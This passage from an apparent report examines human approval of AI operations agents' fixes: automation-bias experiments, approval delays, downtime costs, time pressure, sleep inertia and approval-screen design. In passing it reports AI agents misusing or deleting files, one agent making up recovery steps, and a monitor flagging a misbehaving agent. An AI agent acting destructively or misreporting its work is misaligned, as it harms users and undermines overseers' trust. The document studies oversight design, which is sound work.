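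Students with the monitor overlooked an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. They also followed an average of 3.92 of the monitor's six wrong instructions, although accurate instruments on the same screen contradicted every one. Nearly a quarter followed all six.

The students who had the monitor underestimated its accuracy, guessing on average that it was right about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%. They also did better overall than the students without it, with about 89 correct responses out of 100 compared with 84. A team that adopts an agent could likewise see its results improve while its engineers miss things they would once have noticed.

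Skitka tested whether people saw the contrary evidence and discounted it or never looked. She gave 70 students a written scenario in which a computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges showed the other engine failing, and told them how reliable each source was. On average, the students showed no preference for the computer and chose the more reliable source. She concluded that people in the flight experiments had failed to check the instruments. That is encouraging because showing people evidence is easier than changing how they weigh it. But the students had no joystick to operate, and on-call engineers are never told exactly how reliable their graphs are.

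In another flight experiment, Skitka tested remedies on 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Adding a second crew member made no significant difference to how often they followed the monitor's wrong instructions or missed problems it didn't report. Adding the word "Verify" to each instruction didn't help, and neither did telling students that they must verify. Teaching them about the two errors reduced the average number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six (43%), but had no effect on omissions.

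The experiment had only eight crews for each combination of conditions, so it could have missed modest benefits. The second crew member also had to solve 75 multiplication problems, which may resemble the situation of a colleague asked to co-approve a fix while doing something else.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews research on automation bias and on complacency, which means monitoring an automated system too little. It explains both in terms of attention, although researchers had usually treated them separately. Complacency appears when people have several tasks and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention. An engineer who reviews an agent's diagnosis while answering questions from customer support is in that position.

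### Wrong advice to specialists

Students pressing buttons may have little reason to care about their answers, but the review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study of radiologists doing their own kind of work. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

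| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The rarity of wrong suggestions can't explain these results, because three in ten of the later ones were wrong. Part of the gap in the table comes from correct suggestions helping the radiologists, so the gap overstates the harm done by wrong ones. But *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals, who were significantly less accurate with incorrect AI recommendations than without any AI advice.

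Newer trials use language models, whose advice reads more like an operations agent's. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a mid-2025 trial in which 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations, but for half the physicians the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three cases. These physicians chose the right leading diagnosis 76.1% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the others, an adjusted difference of 18.3 percentage points. If the whole loss came from the three cases with planted errors, accuracy on those cases was about 37 points lower.

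A similar trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 physicians advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Half of them also saw a note on ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, based on the judgement of three other models. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the other half. They may have used the rating to decide which recommendations to check more carefully, or they may just have followed the other models' judgement.

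The evidence is thinner for programmers. In *Do AI models help produce verified bug fixes?* (2025), a debugging experiment, programmers without a language model solved more tasks correctly and fewer incorrectly than those with one. Some who had the model got caught in "hallucination loops", following one piece of wrong advice after another with no chance of success. Differences in skill between the groups may explain some of the gap.

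### How the engineer comes to agree

Effort may partly explain the prod-api approval. The agent has already searched the metrics, the release history and the past incidents, but the engineer would have to open another tool to see the list of changed settings. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system. They corrected fewer of the wrong ones when a correction took extra work, and also when they viewed AI more favourably. Effort is probably not the whole explanation, because Skitka's students only had to glance at another part of the screen and still followed most of the wrong instructions.

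The message also connects its facts into a plausible story. An engineer can easily read "no recent release" as "nothing has changed", and the note that a restart worked in January seems to confirm the diagnosis. The engineer can check at a glance that memory is at 94%, and may then trust the diagnosis too, though the reading doesn't support it. Language models often produce accounts like this. *CloudIR-Bench* (2026), a test of models on cloud incidents, includes a case in which a model correctly said that file uploads were failing but blamed a general fault in a "backend service, API, or database". The real cause was a configuration change in the system that distributes traffic between servers.

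Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which users took fluent writing or the presence of citations as a sign of accuracy. Citations are a poor guide to accuracy, though. For one type of fault, the diagnosis tool in *TriFleetRCA* (2026) named the right cause in all five runs but pointed to the wrong evidence each time. It is less certain whether fluent language makes automation bias worse, since *Augmentation or erosion?* found no study that had tested this directly. The machine's prestige may also matter less than one would think. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes work by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice but the researchers labelled some of it as AI. Inaccurate advice reduced accuracy regardless of its label.

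Finally, the engineer may feel that checking for recent changes was the agent's job. In Skitka's first experiment, students who agreed more strongly that the monitor let them off-load responsibility also followed more of its wrong instructions (a correlation of 0.66). She asked them afterwards, so some may have been rationalising their behaviour. But the agent may not have done the job properly. *Beyond Fault Localization* (2026) analysed 5,000 diagnosis runs by AI agents and found that failed runs more often left decisive evidence unused. An agent could have retrieved the 1:25 change and ignored it, and a three-line summary wouldn't reveal that.

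### Experience, responsibility and past failures

Experience helps, though the most experienced radiologists still got more than half of the ratings wrong when the suggestion was wrong. Experience may also not transfer well. Mitchell and colleagues note that experts rely on AI too much in areas slightly outside their own, such as an experienced developer working in a new programming language. An on-call engineer who covers a dozen services but built only two of them is often in that position. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists working with AI, reports that people who trust the automation more than their own judgement are more likely to go along with it, and that findings on time pressure are mixed.

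Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found no significant effect from holding airline pilots accountable in test scenarios. Pilots who already felt accountable for how they used the automation, however, double-checked it more and made fewer errors. Putting the approver's name in the audit log may therefore do little to make engineers check a diagnosis if they don't already feel responsible for it.

The pilots also tended to "remember" expected cues that had never been there. This is a problem for teams that review incidents by asking people what they saw. The prod-api engineer might sincerely recall checking for recent changes even if they never did.

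Knowing that the system fails may protect people somewhat. In Skitka's table of correlations, students who thought the monitor failed more often made fewer errors, although her text interprets the same figures the opposite way. Seeing ten correct suggestions at the start may have made the radiologists more prone to error, and a trial period in which an agent happens to make no mistakes could do the same to a team.

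### Good advice that people ignore

People also reject correct advice. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the American public followed incorrect AI advice in 9% of trials and West Point cadets in 3.9%. Both groups rejected correct advice significantly more often than they accepted incorrect advice, and the cadets were no more likely than the public to accept correct advice.

Physicians can also fail to use good advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 physicians up to six cases each, and half of the physicians had access to a language model. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, physicians with the model scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, not a significant difference. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it.

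Engineers show some of the same reluctance, as Log-Insight's first users did. *TriFleetRCA* cites a live deployment of another tool whose users trusted its diagnoses but consistently doubted its fixes. The six on-call engineers who assessed *ARGUS* (2026), a diagnosis agent developed within their own organisation, check each command before they run it. That is a good habit, but it wouldn't have caught the mistake on prod-api, because the command to restart the service is correct and only the reason for running it is wrong.

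Engineers at Westermo, an industrial company, tested an agent that explained failed software tests. They valued its log evidence even when they rejected its proposed cause, according to *Supporting Industrial Test-Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Systems* (2026). The prod-api engineer could likewise refuse the restart and investigate the "climbing since 1:30" evidence.

These reports fit a broader pattern. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine used online workers who had no stake in what they were judging. When experts did something close to their real work, the evidence of bias was much weaker or absent. The radiologists are an exception, but they were reading test images with no patient waiting.

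### Which mistake is likelier in an incident

At the rates that Yan and Hossain's group measured, a team that receives 190 sound proposals and 10 faulty ones a month would refuse 11 to 16 of the sound ones and approve four to six of the faulty ones. Wrong refusals would outnumber wrong approvals because far more of the proposals are sound, but engineers would misjudge a much larger share of the faulty ones.

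But those participants saw bad requests far more often than an on-call engineer would. Claude Code's users refused only 3% of prompts, which would be six out of 200. If approvers refused at that rate and caught faulty proposals at the 13.6% rate of Anthropic's testers, they would refuse one or two faulty fixes and four or five sound ones, and approve eight or nine faulty ones. This second estimate is probably closer for routine alerts, where the agent has usually been right and the engineer reviews a familiar request alone.

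Engineers are even more likely to accept a wrong diagnosis when they feel an urge to act. In another of Skitka's scenarios, a reactor might be overheating, and students favoured shutting it down whether the computer or the gauges pointed to a shutdown. They favoured it most strongly when doing nothing could release radiation. An agent nearly always recommends an action during an incident, so engineers have two reasons to approve it: they want to act, and they tend to believe the agent. They are more likely to refuse good advice when the agent is new or when the outage is serious enough to bring in several engineers, who have their own theories about the cause.

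## What does waiting for approval cost, and what does hurry do to judgement?

Every minute that an agent waits for approval during an outage makes the outage a minute longer. A six-minute wait exceeds the monthly downtime allowance of a service that promises 99.99% availability. At plausible error rates, a six-minute approval step is worthwhile only if a faulty fix would do as much harm as several more hours of the same outage. Hurrying the approver can shorten the wait, but most of the delay comes before the approver starts reading, and hurried people tend to follow wrong advice more often.

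### Where the minutes go

Approval latency is the time between the agent's request and the person's decision. At night, the engineer has to wake to the phone, log in, read the proposal, check it and decide. Chen, Pham and McAlister, writing for Elastic, list similar steps for a repair done by hand, plus finding the right console and running the command. An agent with an approval button removes only those last two steps.

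incident.io, which sells on-call software, analysed more than 100,000 incidents for *What does good incident management look like?* It typically took four to five minutes from the first alert until a person wrote something in the incident's chat channel, and nearly twice as long overnight. Yildiz's estimate of four minutes from page to laptop therefore looks optimistic for many teams. Some engineers start debugging before they write anything, though, so the true delay may be a little shorter.

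Acknowledging a page is faster, but it doesn't show that anybody is awake. *Alarm Tones, Voice Warnings, and Musical Treatments*, a review of research on alarms and waking, quotes a firefighter who remembered pressing the button on a pager and going straight back to sleep.

Reaching a decision can take much longer than starting a review. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) describes an incident, disclosed by OpenAI, in which a monitoring system flagged an AI agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The run was stopped two and a half hours after that. The reviewer was dealing with a misbehaving agent rather than a proposed fix.

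Requests can also queue. If a large outage produces ten proposals at once and each takes two minutes to review, the last one waits 18 minutes before anyone opens it.

These waits matter more as the rest of the repair gets faster. Krafton, the company behind the game PUBG: Battlegrounds, cut its average repair time from 53.5 minutes to 10.3. TechTarget's *Datadog shops*, a report on customers of the monitoring company Datadog, gives these figures. A six-minute wait is 11% of the old average and 58% of the new one. A Krafton engineer credited the company's response process, "not some sort of AI magic", and people there still make the decisions. The company also had far fewer incidents by then, so the two averages may cover different kinds of problem.

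*Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026) gives a simple model, untested on real data, of how human review adds to handling time. If an agent takes *A* minutes to handle a case, a review adds *W* minutes, and a share *p* of cases skip review, the average time is *A* + (1 − *p*) × *W*. If the agent needs four minutes and a review adds ten, doubling the agent's speed saves two minutes per incident, while letting half the cases skip review saves five on average. Faster diagnosis therefore won't help much if every fix still has to wait for someone to wake up and approve it.

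### How much downtime a service can afford

In a 30-day month, an availability target of 99.9% allows 43.2 minutes of downtime, 99.99% allows 4.32 minutes, and 99.999% allows about 26 seconds.

During a complete outage, a six-minute wait for approval uses 14% of the month's allowed downtime under a 99.9% availability target, so seven such waits would use nearly all of it. Under a 99.99% target, a single wait exceeds the month's allowance by more than a minute and a half. A team with that target can't require human approval of fixes for total outages and expect to meet it, however good the approver is.

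Most incidents aren't total outages. Many teams count failed requests instead of minutes, so an incident in which 10% of requests fail uses up the allowance a tenth as fast as a total outage. Waiting six minutes then uses as much of it as 36 seconds of total outage. At 3:47 a.m., prod-api had high memory use, but the alert didn't show that customers were affected. Waiting for the engineer may have caused no downtime, as long as memory didn't run out first.

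### When the gate pays for itself

Suppose a gate delays every fix by *w* minutes, and each minute of delay costs *c*. The gate earns that back by stopping faulty fixes, so it pays only if

share of proposals that are faulty × catch rate × loss from a faulty fix > *w* × *c*

If approval takes six minutes and each minute of delay costs $1,000, waiting costs $6,000 per proposal. If 5% of proposals are faulty and the approver catches half of them, approval stops one faulty fix for every 40 proposals. Those 40 waits cost $240,000, so approval saves money only if a faulty fix would do more damage than that on average.

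| Catch rate | Loss from a faulty fix needed to break even | Equivalent in extra outage |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | about $133,000 | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 50% | $240,000 | 4 hours |
| 13.6%, as for Anthropic's testers | about $882,000 | 14 hours 42 minutes |

The last column doesn't depend on the cost per minute. If a faulty fix only prolongs the outage, a higher cost per minute raises both sides of the formula by the same proportion. The risk of a useless restart that wastes ten minutes can't justify an approval gate at any of these catch rates. The risk of a fix that deletes customers' orders might, because that damage doesn't depend on how long the outage lasts.

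The cost per minute matters when the damage is of that other kind, and estimates of it vary a lot. A PagerDuty survey reported in APMdigest's *Customer-Facing Incidents Increased by 43% During the Past Year* put downtime at $4,537 a minute, which raises the break-even loss at a 50% catch rate to about $1.1 million. PagerDuty (2026) says some organisations lose more than $1 million an hour, which would raise the break-even loss to at least $4 million. Both figures describe serious incidents, and PagerDuty has an interest in high figures because it sells software for responding to outages. For a slow memory leak at night, the cost per minute may be close to zero, and then approval is worth waiting for at almost any catch rate.

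The formula leaves out the cost of the engineer's broken sleep and of sound fixes that the approver refuses. In Yan's experiment, people refused about 6% of legitimate requests. If each of these refusals prolonged the outage by 30 minutes, they would add about $1,700 to the average cost of a proposal and raise the break-even loss at a 50% catch rate from $240,000 to about $308,000.

*w* should include only the delay that the gate adds, which depends on when the engineer is woken. If the alert wakes them immediately, they can get to the laptop while the agent investigates, and the gate adds little more than the time to read and check. The arrangement Dhandala described on DevOps Paradox lets the engineer sleep until the fix is ready for review. That is kinder, especially when the agent turns out not to need anyone, but the time it takes to get from bed to laptop then counts towards *w*.

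### Deciding against the clock

The formula treats the wait and the catch rate as separate numbers, but an approver who hurries may shorten one and lower the other.

Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, had members of the public choose medicines for imaginary sick aliens by working through logical rules. An AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% and a wrong one 20%. In an experiment with 316 people, half saw two timers. One counted down the whole session. The other counted down a suggested 60 seconds for each alien, turning orange and then red, but nothing happened when it ran out.

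Among people who saw the recommendation alongside the puzzle, those without timers followed 41% of the wrong or second-best recommendations, and those with timers followed 59%. People with timers spent 41 seconds per alien, compared with 76 for those without. Overall accuracy fell only from 0.77 to 0.74, since most recommendations were good. A team that tracked only how many incidents its engineers closed could miss a similar rise in bad approvals.

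Suppose an engineer needs five minutes to reach the laptop and then behaves like these participants, so that refusing bad advice counts as a catch. Without a timer, the wait is about 6.3 minutes and the catch rate 59%. With one, the wait is 5.7 minutes and the catch rate 41%. At $1,000 a minute and 5% faulty proposals, the break-even loss goes up from about $212,000 to $277,000. Hurrying makes this gate a worse bargain, because it saves half a minute on the part of the delay that was already short. (Aliens aren't outages, and an engineer who normally spends 20 minutes checking would save more.)

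In an earlier experiment, Swaroop and colleagues switched the timers on and off for the same 159 people and found that they did not follow bad advice significantly more often under time pressure. People who had worked with a timer kept working fast after it was removed, which made the two conditions harder to compare. Engineers who learn to approve quickly during bad outages might likewise keep doing so when there is less urgency.

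In other experiments, time pressure also made people rely more on automated advice, but it is less clear whether it made them accept more errors. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, showed 129 people pairs of faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds and asked whether each pair was the same person. Participants then saw the answer of a simulated recognition system, which they knew was right 92.3% of the time, and could change their own. They changed their answer in 17.7% of trials after seeing the faces for 2 seconds and in 14.8% after 10 seconds. They weren't significantly more likely to accept the system's mistakes when rushed, but the system made only two mistakes at each speed, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference.

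When the system was wrong, people who had called their own correct answer a guess gave it up 33% of the time, compared with 6.7% for people who had been definite. An engineer who opens a proposal without having looked at any graphs has at best a guess of their own.

In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, people under high time pressure were right 83.7% of the time, compared with 90.4% under low pressure. Misses rose by 9.4 percentage points and false alarms by 4. If approvers react the same way, hurry will increase approvals of faulty fixes more than rejections of good ones.

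People in a hurry might rely more on AI advice without noticing. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), people had AI advice to help them estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue images. Their average reliance on the advice, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.49 without time pressure and 0.55 with it, while their confidence hardly changed (3.65 and 3.63 out of 5). The difference in reliance is small, and these are raw averages without a test of significance.

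### Four minutes after waking

Sleep inertia is the grogginess and poorer thinking that follow waking. *A preliminary framework for managing sleep inertia in occupational settings* says it is worst immediately after waking and can be more severe after deep sleep, after earlier sleep loss, and between about 3 and 5 a.m. The engineer who opens the prod-api proposal at 3:51 a.m., four minutes after the alert, is inside that window.

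Estimates of how long sleep inertia, the grogginess after waking, lasts start at a few minutes, and *Alarm Tones, Voice Warnings, and Musical Treatments* mentions up to four hours. *Exercising Caution Upon Waking*, a review, gives 15 to 30 minutes as typical and lists logical reasoning and decision making among the abilities affected. In *Evaluate the effectiveness of cognitive stimulation and physiological dynamization on sleep inertia*, people performed worst 5 and 15 minutes after waking, and their performance levelled off at about 35 minutes. If a responder waited 35 minutes after waking to judge a fix during a complete outage, the wait would use 81% of the downtime that a 99.9% availability target allows in a month.

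Sleepiness may not make engineers more easily led by an agent. *Anchoring and Sleep Inertia* found that people woken at night were much sleepier but no more swayed by the first piece of information they saw. It also describes junior officers who were woken early for a simulated crisis and made markedly worse decisions than a group tested during the day. So a woken engineer might follow the agent's suggestion no more readily than usual and still be worse at working out that a slow neighbouring service explains the evidence better.

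A quick response doesn't prove that someone is alert either. *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving*, a study of people woken to take over from an automated driving system, suggests that the stress of being woken from deeper sleep may have made them take over sooner but more hurriedly.

When the service is still working, waiting does little harm. An engineer woken by a request could read it, get up, and look at the graphs properly 15 minutes later, but few would do so when they could press Approve and go back to bed.

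### Targets that reward speed

Companies often add to the pressure by measuring how fast people respond. *MTTA tracking and reporting* (2026), a guide from incident.io, advises engineering leaders to report to their own leadership a four-week rolling trend of the mean time to acknowledge a page. The company's dashboard also breaks the figure down by user, according to *New ways to track MTTA* (2026).

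incident.io is more cautious in its analysis of 100,000 incidents. It says there that average times to acknowledge and recover can mislead, partly because companies disagree about what "resolved" means. It recommends using the time to get people working as a way of understanding the organisation, without setting a specific target. It still suggests that teams confirm whether an incident is real within 15 minutes, or 20 at large companies.

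These figures cover acknowledgement and triage, but a target for total repair time also puts pressure on the approver. Once logged in, the approver can save time only by rushing the reading and checking that catch faulty fixes. A team could avoid this by separately measuring how long approvers take to get to their laptops and trying to shorten only that.

A countdown beside the Approve button has a similar effect. The timers in the alien experiment changed behaviour even though they carried no penalty. Designers have reason to include a countdown because an approver should know that a request is about to expire. Showing when the evidence was collected would convey some of the same urgency and also help the engineer see what to check again.

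### When nobody answers

Sometimes nobody responds at all, and the agent then has to wait, pass the request to someone else, act without permission, or cancel.

Waiting for approval keeps a person in charge, but the outage continues and the evidence goes out of date. Elastic suggests setting the time limit for approval to fit the action. Moving traffic during an outage may need a decision within minutes, while approval for maintenance can stay valid for hours.

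Passing an unanswered request to the next person is standard practice for pages. PagerDuty's *Escalation Policy Basics* gives a default of 30 minutes before an unacknowledged incident is passed on. Datadog's *Escalation Policies* uses five minutes in its example and allows as little as one. incident.io's benchmark is that first responders should miss fewer than 20% of pages. If they missed 20%, passing those pages on after 30 minutes would double the average wait from 6 minutes to 12, and passing them on after five minutes would raise it to 7.

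However, PagerDuty's *Escalation Policies*, a guide to choosing these settings, warns that a very short time limit before escalation doesn't make a service more reliable. It makes the first responder anxious and may irritate the second, who also starts without context. The handover can fail unnoticed, because a half-asleep tap on the phone counts as an acknowledgement and stops the request from moving on, unless the software pages again while the alert is still firing. The second person may also lack permission to approve the fix, since Microsoft lets only SRE Agent Administrators do so.

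Letting an agent act when nobody answers its approval request limits downtime, but the fix then runs with nobody watching. El Bruno (2026) objects to this, as Elastic does, and states the rule "Silence is not consent" in *What happens when nobody approves the agent*.

There is still a case for letting a fix go ahead when the approver doesn't answer. Suppose a faulty fix would cost $500,000, 5% of proposals are faulty and the approver catches half of those. A review is then worth $12,500, or 12.5 minutes of delay at $1,000 a minute. A six-minute wait is worthwhile, but an engineer who hasn't answered after ten minutes is probably asleep, and the remaining wait may be half an hour, so going ahead would be cheaper on average. This argument works only if the team has a decent estimate of the worst the fix could do, and engineers have less reason to respond if they know the fix will go ahead without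 them. The team would have to decide before the incident which fixes are safe enough to go ahead this way.

Cancelling a request that nobody answers prevents an unapproved change. El Bruno built a sample program in which an agent asks to buy shares in a simulated trade. The program gives the user five seconds to answer, asks up to five times, and then denies the request. After one denial, it automatically denies every other request from the same instruction, so the agent can't keep asking until the user approves.

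That works for buying shares, where doing nothing is safe, but during an outage the harm continues while the agent waits. If a sleeping engineer misses a request to approve a restart, that silence could also block a better fix that the agent finds ten minutes later. The sample allows another try after silence but not after an explicit no, and an operations agent would need to keep treating the two differently even after its tries run out.

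Cancelling can also make an incident look finished. Datadog has an option to mark a page as Resolved if nobody responds at any step, so a team that uses it could find in the morning that a problem nobody looked at was marked as resolved. When a request expires, the incident should stay open, and the agent should check memory again before it asks the next person to approve a restart.

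## What should a proposal show the approver?

A proposal should show exactly what the agent will change, what the change will do, and what the agent hasn't checked. In one experiment, showing people the exact action, the steps that led to it and their combined effect more than halved the share of unsafe requests they approved. The agent's reasons for acting are a weaker safeguard, because people often accept a wrong answer when the reasoning sounds sensible.

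### Prompts that show a command but not its effect

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, for example by deleting, overwriting or leaking them. The user's review, or the lack of it, contributed to the misuse in 105 reports. In 80, the user had let the agent run without asking for approval. In 31, the approval prompt was uninformative (some reports are in both groups).

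In one example, Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, proposed to replace one word in one file. It showed the user a chain of shell commands that checked whether the file existed, edited it and searched for the result. The user needed to know only which file would change and what the old and new words were. A short command can be just as hard to judge. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever the script contains.

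Public complaints can't show how often uninformative prompts do harm, because people rarely report a confusing prompt that turned out fine. The two groups are also hard to separate. Zhong and colleagues argue that excessive and uninformative prompts drive people to switch approval off, so some of the 80 may at first have been unable to understand what they were approving.

### Four versions of the same request

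The experiment by Hossain and colleagues had four groups of 20 volunteers, each of which saw a different version of the approval screen.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The description and the exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
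| Those details, the user's original restriction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around their combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

For the auditor's file, the last screen showed that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and that sending it would give the auditor those rows. The screen didn't label this a violation, so the reader had to compare it with the user's restriction, which was quoted at the top.

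Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Reorganising it may have reduced unsafe approvals further. The adjusted estimate was 7.9 percentage points fewer, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more.

As the screens got fuller, people got better at telling unsafe requests from legitimate ones. Their sensitivity, a measure from signal detection theory, rose from about 1.3 with the short description to about 1.8 with the fullest screen. They also refused slightly more legitimate requests, but the rise in sensitivity suggests that they had not simply become more likely to refuse any request.

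Approvers took 17 seconds longer to judge a proposal with the fullest screen than with the short description, or just under an hour a month for 200 proposals. The extra time per proposal is small compared with the minutes an engineer needs to reach a laptop. Suppose reaching the laptop takes five minutes, an outage costs $1,000 a minute and 5% of proposals are faulty. An approval gate is then justified if a faulty fix would cause a loss of at least about $234,000 with the short description, or about $147,000 with the fullest screen. In practice, approvers would probably catch a smaller share of faulty proposals than they did in the experiment, where half the requests were unsafe.

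The fullest screen, which showed the combined effect, didn't help with unsafe requests that depended on a chain of several earlier steps. People approved 7 of 30 of these with that screen, the same number as with the log. This matters for incidents because the real cause may be two or three services away from the one that raised the alert.

### Target, effect, harm and undoing

Showing the exact target helps the approver notice when an agent has chosen the wrong one. Anthropic describes an agent that was asked to "cancel my job", searched a shared cluster, picked the job with the closest name and tried to delete it. A request to "cancel the job" would look fine to an approver, who might notice the mistake if the request included the job's full name and owner. In one of Zhong's reports, an agent tried to delete a file named "~" and deleted the user's home folder, because the command line treats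 that character as shorthand for the folder.

The software should take the target from the command that will run, as Hossain and colleagues recommend, since the agent's paraphrase could repeat the mistake it made in choosing the target. It should also check again if the command changes after the approver has read it. The fall in unsafe approvals from 55% to 43.3% is the best evidence for showing exact details, although it comes from comparing two groups of 20.

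A proposal should state the fix's expected effect specifically enough that it can be proved wrong. For prod-api, a useful prediction is "Memory should fall below 50% within five minutes and stay there until morning." If the real cause is a setting someone changed at 1:25, memory will climb again after the restart. At its earlier pace it will pass 50% within about half an hour, so the team will learn early that the diagnosis was wrong. The prediction may also lead an engineer reading it at 3:51 to ask why memory should stay down, but this is a guess. Hossain's last screen is the closest test of it, and the gain there was uncertain.

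The approver also needs to know what else the fix could harm. Zhong and colleagues found harm outside the project the agent was working on in 42% of the incidents and demonstrated attacks they examined. Agents can be wrong about how far harm could spread, and Anthropic's examples include an agent that mistakes a shared resource for a test copy. The list of services that depend on prod-api should therefore come from the company's own records rather than the agent's understanding.

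No experiment here isolates the effect of showing the scope of harm. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 81.3% of practitioners said they were more likely to grant a permission whose scope was clearly bounded. So this information would influence approvers' decisions but might not make those decisions more accurate.

Approvers should spend longer on actions that can't be undone. In 40% of Zhong's reports that describe recovery, the loss was permanent. In 29%, repair took substantial effort, and in 31% the damage was easy to reverse. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission prompts show whether an action can be rolled back and how, with stronger warnings when it can't.

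Labeling a fix "reversible" could backfire if approvers relax when they see the word, as some people did about suspicious software because they had antivirus protection. Approvers also can't rely on the agent's word alone that a fix can be undone, since one agent in Zhong's collection made up the steps for recovering from its mistake. The proposal should name a specific way to undo the fix, such as restoring a backup, and say when that backup was made. A restart can't be undone, because it discards any waiting requests along with the contents of memory.

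### Explanations and how easily people can check them

Vendors often respond to these problems by having the agent explain itself. Hossain and colleagues drew on two earlier papers about explanations. In *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) found that explanations can make people accept an AI system's advice more often, whether it is right or wrong. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) found that explanations can reduce overreliance, and attributed this to how much easier an explanation makes it to check the answer.

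For prod-api, the explanation "memory is rising because of a leak, so a restart will help" doesn't make the proposal easier to check. A graph of memory use that marks every release and settings change takes a few seconds to read, and it would show that memory began climbing just after the 1:25 change.

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tested explanations of an agent's work in three studies with 12 people each, all employees of a large technology company. The agent browsed the web to answer questions. In the second study, people judged its finished answers with the help of one of three summaries:

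- a flowchart of the steps it had taken
- a written justification with links to screenshots
- a checklist of what a correct answer required, with a list of assumptions the agent had made

When the answer was wrong, people judged it correctly in 9 of 23 cases with the flowchart, 12 of 23 with the written justification and 15 of 23 with the checklist. They could also answer that the information was insufficient, which counted as correct for some questions. The ranking is tentative because the numbers are small and each summary came with different questions. But people who accepted a wrong answer often said the process looked reasonable. One wrote that the steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct". Others were reassured that there was any evidence at all.

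The checklist took longest, averaging nearly nine minutes per answer, compared with six and a half for each of the others. Those times include thinking aloud for the researchers, so they aren't a guide to how long an engineer would need.

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a new display around the checklist. People found errors about 0.65 standard deviations faster with it, but their overall accuracy barely changed. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. A team that tests a new approval message by asking engineers whether they feel surer of their decisions could easily adopt one that makes them more confident in their mistakes.

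### Contrary evidence, alternatives and confidence

Many people liked that the checklist listed assumptions, and two used the list to find errors. People also wanted to know what the agent had looked for but not found. One person ranked the checklist first because the other summaries suggested confidence "when there really wasn't any".

Approval messages rarely include evidence against the proposed fix. Microsoft's request lists three facts in favour of a restart and none against it. One of those facts, the climb since 1:30, could also count against a slow leak because it began abruptly.

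An agent that has settled on a diagnosis may not recognise evidence against it, so if asked for counterarguments it may give weak ones. A more dependable method is for the team to list the sources that an investigation of the alert should cover, such as releases, settings, neighbouring services and traffic, and for software to report which of them the agent did not query. If the agent has access to the missing sources and there is time, the software should send it back to check them before waking anyone. The approver then sees only the gaps that the agent could not close itself.

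Listing the alternatives the agent rejected would help the approver see that a restart is one choice among several. The list should include waiting, because an engineer who is shown only one action, with buttons to approve or reject it, may not consider waiting. In the first of Grunde-McLaughlin's studies, people wanted to be able to suggest something else, as well as accept or reject, when the agent asked for approval. None of these studies tested whether listing alternatives helps people catch a faulty proposal.

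A confidence figure is useful only if it is higher for sound proposals than for faulty ones. If 95% of an agent's fixes work and every message shows "95% confident", the figure doesn't help the approver judge a particular fix, but it does give them one more reason to approve it. The traffic-light ratings that seemed to help physicians are more encouraging, but they came from models other than the one that gave the advice.

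A track record is easier to interpret. For prod-api, it would show that one restart after a similar alert worked and that nobody confirmed the cause.

### Asking the engineer first

Another approach is to make approvers form their own view before they see the agent's. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) found that cognitive forcing functions, which are designs that push people to think for themselves, can reduce overreliance on AI advice. During an incident, the screen could show the memory graph and ask the approver for the most likely cause before revealing the proposed restart.

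Suppose the first guess takes five minutes because the engineer has to investigate properly, which lengthens the wait from 6 minutes to 11. If approvers caught 50% of faulty proposals before, they would need to catch about 92% to stop as many per minute of waiting during an outage. Few changes to a screen are likely to raise the catch rate that much.

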